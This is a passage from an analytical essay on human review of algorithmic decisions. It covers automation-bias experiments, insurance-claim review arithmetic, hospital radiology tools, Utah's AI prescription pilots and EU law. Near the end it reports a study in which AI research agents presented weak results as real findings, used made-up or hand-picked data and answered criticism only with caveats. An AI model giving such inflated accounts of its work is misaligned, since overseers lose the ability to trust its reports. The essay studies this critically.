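People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people recruited online to read short profiles of real American defendants. For each defendant, they estimated the chance that the person, if released before trial, would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. Some participants also saw a risk score from a machine-learning model. Each estimate earned

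reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% for someone who caused no trouble therefore earned 0.91.

People averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but the score alone would have averaged 0.807. Participants departed from the score in 59% of their estimates, which on the whole made them less accurate. They estimated above it 36% more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They couldn't tell how accurate the score was, and the more confident they felt, the worse they did. The ten people who said they simply followed the score did best, though that is a very small group.

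However, the experiment gave reviewers little chance to improve on the model's predictions. The profiles contained the five facts the model had used, plus race and gender, so participants had almost no relevant information that the model lacked. A judge can also hear from the defendant's lawyer. The claims handler can get extra information in a similar way if she can phone the bus driver, but if she sees only a summary of the form, her position is closer to that of Green and Chen's participants.

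A better-known experiment seems to show that good AI makes people lazy. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always.

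Dell'Acqua theorises that people make less effort as the AI improves, because checking it seems less worthwhile. If so, a better AI can produce worse decisions. Recruiters with the weaker AI did spend longer on each application, about 30 seconds compared with 19 for those with the 85% version. But recruiters with no AI spent only 20 seconds, so the weaker AI seems to have raised attention above its usual level, and the better one hardly reduced it.

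The difference in accuracy was also small. Recruiters chose correctly 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Chance could easily explain the one-point gap between the two AIs. On a second measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's advantage was borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same figures, that recruiters relied too little on the better AI. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its suggestions, but their overrides reduced this to 74%. More experienced recruiters gained less even from the almost perfect AI, apparently because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement. Collins also doubts that the main result would replicate, since the recruiters' instructions described the two systems in nearly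 the same words. His argument about accuracy is stronger, but Dell'Acqua's worry about effort still matters to an organisation that wants its staff to keep reading files.

### When do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23.

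The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The table shows two tasks from one of the pooled experiments, along with the recruiters.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
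| Identifying birds in photographs (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Choosing job candidates, weaker AI (Dell'Acqua) | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Choosing job candidates, better AI (Dell'Acqua) | 72% | 85% | 74% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has misidentified a sparrow species, but hardly anyone is good at spotting fake hotel reviews. The hypothesis fits the bird and hotel results well. It also gives firms a reason to care about skill erosion, because a reviewer who loses her knowledge of flooded kitchens may also lose the ability to tell when to doubt the score.

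In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the claims handler does. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. As models improve, human reviewers will presumably lower accuracy on more tasks.

We can learn little about ambiguity from these experiments, though. To be included, an experiment had to measure how well people and the AI each performed alone. That required knowing what counted as a good answer, so a file open to several interpretations would have been hard to score.

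### Experiments from 2026

Newer studies have mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, their estimates moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38. Chance could produce that split, so the advice may have done no net harm at this threshold. Under time pressure, experts gave in to wrong advice about as often, but their estimates seemed to be further from the truth.

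The 38 harmful changes amount to about 7% of the assessments, but this low rate may not apply to the claims handler. These experts had committed themselves to an estimate before they saw the AI's, whereas she sees the score before she has formed an opinion.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers were faster and more accurate with an AI assistant. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Before granting one, a reviewer should check that the creditor's papers meet requirements such as a correct address and a debt that isn't too old to enforce. The assistant, which cited the documents, raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%, and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. On one requirement, the balance when the lender wrote off the debt, reviewers made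 62% fewer errors.

Reviewers can check faster and better with AI than without it, but outperforming unaided people is the easier of the two standards Vaccaro and colleagues used. The reviewers also worked from a list of requirements that set out what to ask. Answering those questions more accurately is valuable to a person who may owe nothing, but it doesn't test whether reviewers would notice something odd that wasn't on the list.

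*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) claims more broadly that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three experts assessed 280 runs of research without knowing how each had been produced. In one arrangement, a researcher could refuse to approve a study after finding a flaw in its design, and the experiment counted the refusal as a success. This is sensible, because reviewers are supposed to stop bad studies, but it also favours caution. A researcher who found fault with every study would let no failures through but would also publish nothing.

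Outside experiments, qualified people sometimes approve invented material. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited invented cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial judge caught them, and the judge relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside. The paper also cites a study of medical summaries written by language models, which found invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because nothing in the summary shows the doctor that something is missing. To find them, she would have to read the full record, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

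It's hard to say how often reviewers fail in ordinary jobs. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Real reviewers may do better than the people in those studies because they know the customer, or worse because they stopped reading the cases years ago.

### Why approving everything can score 98%

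Suppose the insurer's system proposes 1,000 refusals in a month, of which 980 are right and 20 would wrongly deny honest customers. A handler who approves all of them without reading them scores 98% for accuracy.

Her colleague reads every file. She catches half of the 20 errors, but she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 980 correct refusals, or about 29. Her score is

(980 − 29.4 + 10) / 1,000 = 96.06%.

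She has rescued ten honest customers, but her accuracy is about two points lower than that of the colleague who did nothing. Even if she had caught all 20 errors, her accuracy would have been only 97.1%.

To see when reading the files pays, let a be the share of cases the system gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. She improves on the system only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × f, which rearranges to

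c / f > a / (1 − a).

For a system that is right 98% of the time, the right-hand side is 49, so she has to be at least 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The careful handler's ratio is about 17, so her review makes this system's decisions less accurate. With a system that is right 85% of the time, she would need a ratio of only 5.7, and the same work would raise accuracy to about 90%. The participants' briefing in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that organisations use only systems that are very good at their task, which makes errors hard for overseers to detect.

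A manager who sets an accuracy target rewards passive approval. Even a conscientious handler will learn to disagree less if her score drops whenever she disagrees with the system.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the insurer values the harm of refusing an honest customer at £16,000 and loses £4,000 when it pays a false claim. The careful handler prevents £160,000 of harm and lets through about £118,000 of false claims, so her work is worth about £42,000 more than her colleague's, despite her lower accuracy. If the insurer values the harm at only £1,000, the false claims she lets through cost far more than the harm she prevents.

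Using her judgement is different from being accurate or valuable. She overturned about 39 refusals and was right about ten of them. If she had picked 39 files at random, she would probably have found one error at most. She is plainly seeing something in the files she reads, but the accuracy score doesn't reflect this. A high rate of disagreement doesn't prove that someone is using judgement either, since picking files at random would also produce one.

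The difference matters most when the mix of cases changes. If a water main bursts next month and the system proposes to refuse claims from forty flooded households, the passive handler will approve all forty refusals. The insurer could not foresee this from last month's 98%. The careful handler might notice that the addresses are all on one street, but she may have stopped looking after a year of accuracy bonuses.

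An insurer can reasonably care only about accuracy when handling claims for leaking dishwashers. In that case, it would do better to let the system decide the claims than to pay someone to approve its decisions. If the insurer wants its staff to keep their judgement, it has to make that a separate goal with its own measure.

### Approval as a licence

Laws and official guidance often require human oversight when governments use algorithms. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argues that they can do harm.

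Green first argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. A handler who clicks "approve" once a minute may satisfy the letter of such a rule. Other policies leave the final decision to a person's discretion. Green replies that people use discretion badly, sometimes deferring too much and sometimes too little. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were, while American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants. Green and Chen report that after Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in 2011, the scores recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only to 35% before falling back.

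The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer understands the algorithm and considers all the relevant information. However, Green finds that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that automation bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to check.

Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard can lead officials to accept an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, because they believe a person will catch the errors. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use scores that only confirm what judges would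 have done anyway, and that if scores do change sentences, the court should have asked whether they were good enough to do so.

How often a reviewer agrees with an algorithm is a poor test of whether they are really reviewing, although some official guidance warns that agreeing too often means they are not. A perfect reviewer of a system that is right 98% of the time would agree with it 98% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from approving every case without reading the files. Green thinks that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

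His account of the evidence is somewhat one-sided. He only briefly mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Calling judges' overrides harmful also assumes that the scores measure what judges should care about, and his own work with Chen gives reason to question that. And Robodebt became much worse after the department took its compliance officers away.

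But those officers investigated cases, whereas Green's criticism concerns people who judge an algorithm's output as it appears. The history of Robodebt is therefore compatible with his argument, and suggests that reviewers protect people mainly when they can gather their own evidence.

Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. Someone would then have to test the claims handler's one-minute review before relying on it. Institutional oversight could still fail, as it did with Robodebt, when officials misled the Ombudsman examining the scheme and ministers then used his report to defend it.

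### Who takes the blame

Green also objects that oversight rules move responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it.

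Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the indirect reading was wrong, so operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the troublesome filters that started the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

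The operators made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she objects that the public account left out other causes. She sees the same pattern in the crash of Air France 447. She also discusses the safety driver who faced possible criminal charges after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Famous accidents like these show how the pattern works, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

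At the insurer, the handler's name is on the refusal of the bus driver's claim. If a newspaper takes up his case, the firm can say that a trained member of staff reviewed it. She had the authority to stop the refusal, but she had only a minute, a summary and a list of reasons that didn't include the true one. She may also expect more trouble for overriding a refusal than for approving it. If she approves a wrongful refusal, she can point to the score, but if she pays a claim that turns out to be false, the mistake is hers alone.

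The insurer can't assume that the handler will check more carefully because her name is on the letter and she could be blamed. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect on how well they did. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

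## Under what conditions does human review preserve interpretation?

The claims handler sees the system's answer before she has thought about the claim. Radiologists at a large teaching hospital in a US city worked in the opposite order, making their own diagnosis from the images before looking at what an AI tool had found. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 of these radiologists in three departments during 2019, observing their work for more than 500 hours and recording over 1,000 cases.

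### Three hospital departments

Each department had its own tool. None of the tools gave reasons for its results, and in all three departments the tool and the radiologist disagreed more often than not.

The lung specialists searched CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A scan can show hundreds of white circles that are only normal tissue or bone. When the tool marked a spot that a radiologist had passed over, she zoomed in, scrolled back and forth through the tissue around it, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. Three unexpected marks puzzled one radiologist, who examined each, accepted two and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation".

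The breast specialists also had earlier images and medical records to consult, but each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on an average case. The tool marked many spots they had already judged harmless, so they glanced at its marks and moved on.

The third group estimated children's bone age by comparing a hand X-ray with a textbook's standard images, one for each year of growth. Their tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", more precise than the textbook allowed. They had nothing else to examine, so they looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their minds.

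| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material to examine | Adjustable CT scans, earlier scans, records | Mammograms, earlier images, records | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Time | Strong pressure to work quickly | Under three minutes a case | Strong pressure to work quickly |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated it | Dismissed it | Looked again and kept their own answer |

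Questioning the tool took the lung specialists extra time, though nobody measured how much. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in real doubt, whereas the tool gave one on every case. One lung specialist thought it was "worth the extra time". But companies promise that such tools will improve efficiency, and Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who believe this may allow less time for each case, which would discourage the questioning.

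They regard what happened in the other two departments as close to automation, because people who accept or ignore a result without thinking about it add nothing to it. That description doesn't fit the breast specialists well, because they ignored the tool only after reading the images themselves, and so were still interpreting every case. The tool gave them little help, whereas the lung specialists could test its reading against their own. The study had no full record of patients' later health, so it is unclear which department's patients were better off.

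Better explanations might help. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues on ethical grounds that medical AI should let doctors see how it reaches its recommendations, so that they can engage with them critically. The bone-age tool could have produced a map of the areas that mattered most to its answer, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make questioning easier, but not to give anyone the time or the wish to do it. In an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar instead propose clearly separating the work of AI from that of radiologists, because they think doctors are now "stuck between distrust and dependence".

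Three departments are too few to show which difference between them mattered most, but together with other research they suggest seven conditions that help reviewers keep interpreting cases.

### Forming a view first

Once the handler has read "fraud, 0.83", she is likely to see the plumber's invoice as part of a fraud. If she writes down what she thinks happened and only then sees the score, she can compare the two. A disagreement between them is a cue to look at the file again.

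Of the seven conditions, this one has the most direct experimental support. *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning* (Varone, Bolici and Crowston, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance on it. People who rely less on the AI follow fewer of its wrong answers, but they may still not notice that a file has two sensible readings. People can also be swayed after forming their own opinion. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all recorded an estimate before seeing the AI's, and some still abandoned a correct one.

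Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, suggest taking the idea further in court by having a judge predict a defendant's risk before seeing the system's score. If the two differed widely, both the judge and the system would have to list their reasons. They offer this as a possibility to explore and have not tried it.

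The main drawback is that the insurer loses most of the time it hoped to save. If a handler needs 15 minutes to form her own view of a claim, 1,000 proposed refusals take 250 hours, compared with about 17 hours at a minute each. As a compromise, the insurer could hide the score on a random tenth of the files. The month's work would then take 40 hours, and she would still regularly have to think a claim through from the beginning.

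### Information the model lacks

A reviewer who has only the model's inputs can reconsider its answer but has no new evidence to test it against. The bone-age specialists were in roughly this position. The lung specialists could also consult a patient's history and a scan from five years earlier. If a nodule hadn't grown in that time, it was probably harmless.

The evidence for this condition comes from comparing cases. Extra information was clearly not enough in the breast department, where specialists had plenty of it but no time to use it to assess the tool's marks. It mattered in Robodebt, where compliance officers could demand detailed pay records until their department removed the officers from the process. A good experiment would give some reviewers a telephone and others only the file, then compare how many second readings each group produced.

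Phone calls and site visits cost money, and the extra information they provide can mislead. A handler who rings the bus driver may learn that the road was flooded, or she may just dislike his manner. Pääkkönen and colleagues describe a similar case from Virginia Eubanks's research on housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. An algorithm ranked applicants by need, using a survey that staff at various agencies filled in with them. The agencies recorded the same applicants differently, partly because of what staff thought of the applicants' attitudes.

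### Time and authority to overrule

The breast specialists were free to overrule their tool, but they didn't have time to find out whether they should. The claims handler has the same problem, and the extra effort of overruling may also put her off, as it did the people who checked an AI's labels.

Lebovitz and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that having to explain why they overruled an AI might encourage professionals to question it more carefully. Both could happen, because a handler might disagree less often but think harder about each disagreement. The insurer could avoid favouring approval by requiring the same short note for either decision. At two minutes each, notes for 1,000 files would add about 33 hours of work a month.

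Pääkkönen and colleagues ask where people keep discretion, the freedom to use their own judgement, after an organisation automates its decisions. They draw on Michel Crozier's study of a French industrial monopoly that had rules for almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they decided how and when to do it, which gave them unintended power over the factory. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that people likewise keep discretion wherever they remain unsure how an algorithm works in practice. They call this uncertainty, meaning that nobody can calculate the odds, so the term also covers some of what Weick called ambiguity.

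They find such discretion in three places. Judges in Angèle Christin's research ignored, manipulated or openly criticised risk scores, and could do so because legal tradition gave them the authority to decide how much weight to give a new kind of evidence. In Los Angeles, the agency staff could decide how to record each answer. On websites where people do small tasks for pay, software accepts or rejects the work and nobody can easily override it, so workers advise one another through private channels on what it will accept.

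The essay's cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how much discretion usually survives. They suggest that an insurer trying to find who still interprets claims should look beyond the official reviewer. Someone who helps callers with the web form, and decides whether a flooded kitchen counts as "burst pipe" or "other", may affect the outcome more than the handler does. But discretion doesn't guarantee good interpretation, since a judge who ignores every score may have thought hard about each defendant or may simply dislike computers.

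### Feedback on outcomes

A handler who never learns what happened in the kitchens she reads about can't tell which of her doubts deserve attention. The same is true at the hospital, where a breast specialist once asked a patient to return because of a spot the tool had left unmarked. A colleague who examined the new images judged it benign. The tool may have been right, but it would take years of following the patient's health to be sure.

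This condition is supported mostly by argument. The traders at AllGI provide some indirect evidence: they received a score soon after every trade and went on learning alongside their machine, but there was no comparison group without scores. Varone and colleagues propose, for others to test, that feedback, incentives for accuracy and time set aside for checking will lead people to verify AI output more actively and so keep their skills.

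Bad feedback can be worse than none. If the insurer counts every refusal that nobody appeals as correct, the handler will come to believe that people who don't reply are dishonest. Useful feedback has to come from a source other than the score and the customer's silence, such as a loss adjuster who visits a few kitchens chosen at random from refused claims. If a visit costs £300, five a week would cost £78,000 a year.

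### Regular practice without the system

Even the lung specialists came to rely on their tool. When it failed to load one afternoon, one specialist messaged and telephoned the technician, then worked on another case while she waited. She scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool. She could still do the work, but she was no longer comfortable doing it alone.

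Varone and colleagues describe work with AI as a cycle in which a person frames a problem, prompts the system, interprets the output and verifies it. They think learning depends above all on verification, because it exposes differences between what the person expected and what the system produced. People learn about the task when they ask why the system gave its answer and what else might fit, but if they only skim the answer, they get the work done and learn little. They expect this difference in learning to be greatest for people with moderate skill, who can sense that an answer is wrong but can't always say why. Novices often miss the error, while experts know enough to check quickly.

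Their paper is theoretical, but includes some early remarks from interviews with 16 academics and students who use AI to write research software. One interviewee didn't look closely at the code until the results failed "a sniff test". This is a sensible way to save time, but it works only for someone who already knows roughly what the results should look like. Verification therefore depends on the knowledge it is supposed to maintain, so people need another way to acquire that knowledge.

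Varone and colleagues suggest exercises that people do by hand before using AI, and rotation between jobs, but list both among the ideas that researchers have yet to evaluate. At the insurer, this would mean giving handlers some of the ordinary claims that the system normally settles alone, because handling routine claims for leaking dishwashers teaches them to recognise an unusual kitchen claim. Handlers will be slower than the system and sometimes wrong, but the insurer can protect customers by comparing each handler's decision with the system's before sending any letter.

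Practice and verification can both leave the original question unexamined, so it matters that people sometimes also frame the question themselves, starting with the customer's own account instead of a proposed refusal.

### Discussion among reviewers

Colleagues in the breast department often disagreed about whether a spot was malignant, because a mammogram can support several readings. They could ask one another for reasons, which they couldn't do with the tool. In the old claims office, the former fraud investigator and her colleague from the phone lines helped each other in the same way.

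Discussion helps only if someone has something to add. Two bone-age specialists tried to work out together whether their tool used the wrist bones, but neither had any way to find out, and one ended the conversation with "It's a mystery".

The case for discussion comes from sensemaking theory and from simulations such as March's, in which groups learn more when their members don't agree too soon. Varone and colleagues list structured peer review as an idea to evaluate. A one-hour meeting of five handlers takes five hours of paid time, and they may spend it agreeing with the most senior person present. If each handler wrote down their interpretation of the file beforehand, it would be harder for the group to drop a minority view unnoticed.

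### Power to change the system's categories

Suppose the handler works out that a water main has burst. If she can only overrule refusals one at a time, the system will keep proposing them and she will have to be on duty to stop each one. Her interpretation lasts longer if she can get "water from outside the property" added to the form and get the model changed so that it no longer treats a cluster of claims as a sign of fraud.

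Crozier defined a bureaucratic system as one that can't easily correct its behaviour when it makes errors. At a Paris clerical agency he studied, managers responded to sudden peaks in work by enforcing the rules more strictly, which made low staff morale worse. Robodebt had a similar weakness, since Human Services corrected the debts that tribunals overturned but kept calculating others by the same method. These cases show what can happen when reviewers lack the power to correct the system, but not that reviewers who have it will use it well, so the condition remains unproven.

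There are good reasons to limit reviewers' power to change a system. American regulators do not let an approved medical AI tool keep learning while doctors use it, though its maker can seek approval for each new version. Doctors therefore know they are using the version that regulators examined, but they can't correct it themselves. If any handler could alter the insurer's categories, two customers claiming for the same flood might get different answers in the same week, and nobody could compare this year's figures with last year's. A safer rule would let any reviewer propose a change, require a named manager to answer within a fixed time, and suspend similar refusals in the meantime. The insurer would pay some claims late as a result, and a few of those delays would be unnecessary.

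### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how quickly an organisation can move from checking every case to checking a few. In October 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages.

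| Stage | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| After that | Reviews a sample of issued prescriptions each week |

After the first stage, the physician can no longer prevent a mistake, only discover it afterwards.

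The risks are modest because the system treats only adults, doesn't cover severe acne, and can choose only from approved topical treatments. It works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data. According to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. Restricting the choice of treatments limits how much harm a wrong choice can do, but all of them are for acne. If a rash only looks like acne, somebody has to question the diagnosis, and a physician who checks whether the treatment suits the stated condition may not.

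The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm. This gives the company a financial reason to look for mistakes. However, the company's chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians who oversee the pilot, so the review isn't fully independent. A reviewer who wants to change the approved programme needs written agreement from the company and two state offices, which protects patients from casual changes but would slow down a necessary one.

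Utah has a separate pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that about 10% go to random review after that. By mid-2026 a practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The plan reduces checking one class at a time, which makes sense because a good record with one drug is little evidence of how the AI will handle another. But if difficult cases are rare, the first 250 may not include any, so reaching that number is a weak reason to relax review.

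### How often a sample contains an ambiguous case

Suppose the home insurer copies Utah's last stage. Its system decides 5,000 claims a week, 1 in 500 of them is ambiguous, and an auditor reads 50 chosen at random. The chance that her sample contains at least one ambiguous case is

1 − (499/500)⁵⁰ = 9.5%.

On average, she will wait between ten and eleven weeks to see her first ambiguous claim, and in that time the system will decide about 105 of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would have to read about 1,500 files, which would take her 30 weeks. If the insurer raised her sample to 500 files a week, or 10% of its claims, her weekly chance of seeing one would rise to 63%, but the reading would take ten times as long.

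She also has to recognise an ambiguous case when she sees it. Let q be the share of cases that are ambiguous, r the chance that she recognises one, and n the size of the sample. Her chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q × r)ⁿ.

If she recognises half of them, a weekly sample of 50 gives her a 4.9% chance. The chance falls to 2% if she has read so few unusual files that she recognises only a fifth.

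The same sample works well for measuring common errors. If the system were wrong about 4% of claims, 50 files would contain two errors on average, and a few months of auditing would give the insurer a good estimate of the error rate. So a sampling scheme can measure ordinary performance accurately while the auditor hardly ever sees an ambiguous case.

Random sampling is particularly bad at revealing a pattern spread over several files. Suppose forty of the week's 5,000 claims come from the street with the burst main. The sample has about a one in three chance of including any of them, but only a 6% chance of including two or more, and the auditor can't detect a problem with the street from a single flooded kitchen. She would do better to spend part of her time on files grouped by postcode, on complaints, and on claims where customers chose "other". Choosing files this way targets problems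 the insurer already suspects, so she should keep some random files as well.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that resemble some of these conditions. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

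These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for eight categories of high-risk system by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the content of the oversight duties unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), which argues that the Act demands too much, criticises the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought time.

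Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own side and contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder for a firm to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human approval step.

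| Condition | Support for it | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a view first | Experiments on overreliance | No duty | No duty |
| Information the model lacks | Comparison of cases | No duty to gather any | The person can give their side |
| Time and authority to overrule | An experiment on effort, field studies | Power to override, but no minimum time | Human intervention on request |
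| Feedback on outcomes | Mostly argument | Ability to watch for anomalies | Only from people who contest a decision |
| Regular unaided practice | Argument, plus trials with learners | No duty | No duty |
| Discussion among reviewers | Argument and simulations | Two people must confirm certain biometric matches | No duty |
| Power to change categories | Argument from failures | No duty | No duty |

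Both laws are meant to protect people from harmful decisions, not to keep an organisation able to interpret unusual cases, so it isn't surprising that neither covers unaided practice. The requirement for competent overseers comes closest, but an insurer could train its staff to operate the system without ever having them assess a flooded kitchen themselves. Article 14 also concerns what overseers are able to do, but an overseer with the power to override a decision may have only a minute to use it.

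The AI Act also has a gap in coverage. Its high-risk list includes systems that decide on public benefits, so it would probably cover a European scheme like Robodebt. For insurance, the list includes only systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. If the home insurer operated in the EU, Article 14 would not apply to its claims system.

The bus driver would have to rely on Article 22 to ask for a person to review his claim. He could tell the reviewer that the road outside had been flooded, the one fact the form left out, and she might then pay him. His neighbours would each have to make the same request, and if the insurer sent the forty objections to forty different handlers, it could settle all of them without anyone realising that the water main had burst.

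## Can AI do or support the sensemaking itself?

Suppose the insurer gives the forty objections to a language model instead of to forty handlers. The model reads them within minutes, along with notes of the complaint calls, and a manager asks it what might explain them. It could easily suggest a burst water main as well as a fraud ring, although the claims form has no category for burst water mains.

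The claims system couldn't do this because its designers had chosen the question in advance. Much of the argument that delegation erodes sensemaking assumes systems like this. Language models have made that assumption unsafe, and so have agents, which are models that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. An agent could go on to search the water company's notices for that week. But besides suggesting a second reading, sensemaking requires somebody to test the readings, abandon the one that fails and decide what the organisation should do.

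### Six days on an open question

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified answers. At work, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on something closer to real work. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, so that no model could look up the findings. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

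The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed their approach. They also asked AI reviewers for criticism. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

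So the agents kept their approach despite cues that it was failing. Weick described people clinging to their first explanation in the same way.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures, so the fault probably wasn't limited to one model. The researchers also supplied the questions, so the agents didn't have to decide what to ask, which is the hardest part of an ambiguous situation. The insurer's puzzle is easier than the agents' task in other ways, because burst mains are familiar and checking for one takes an afternoon.

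In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite the rejected papers, which came from a study all three took part in. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding or mathematics problems because a computer can check each answer. It is much harder to train a model to choose a good research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

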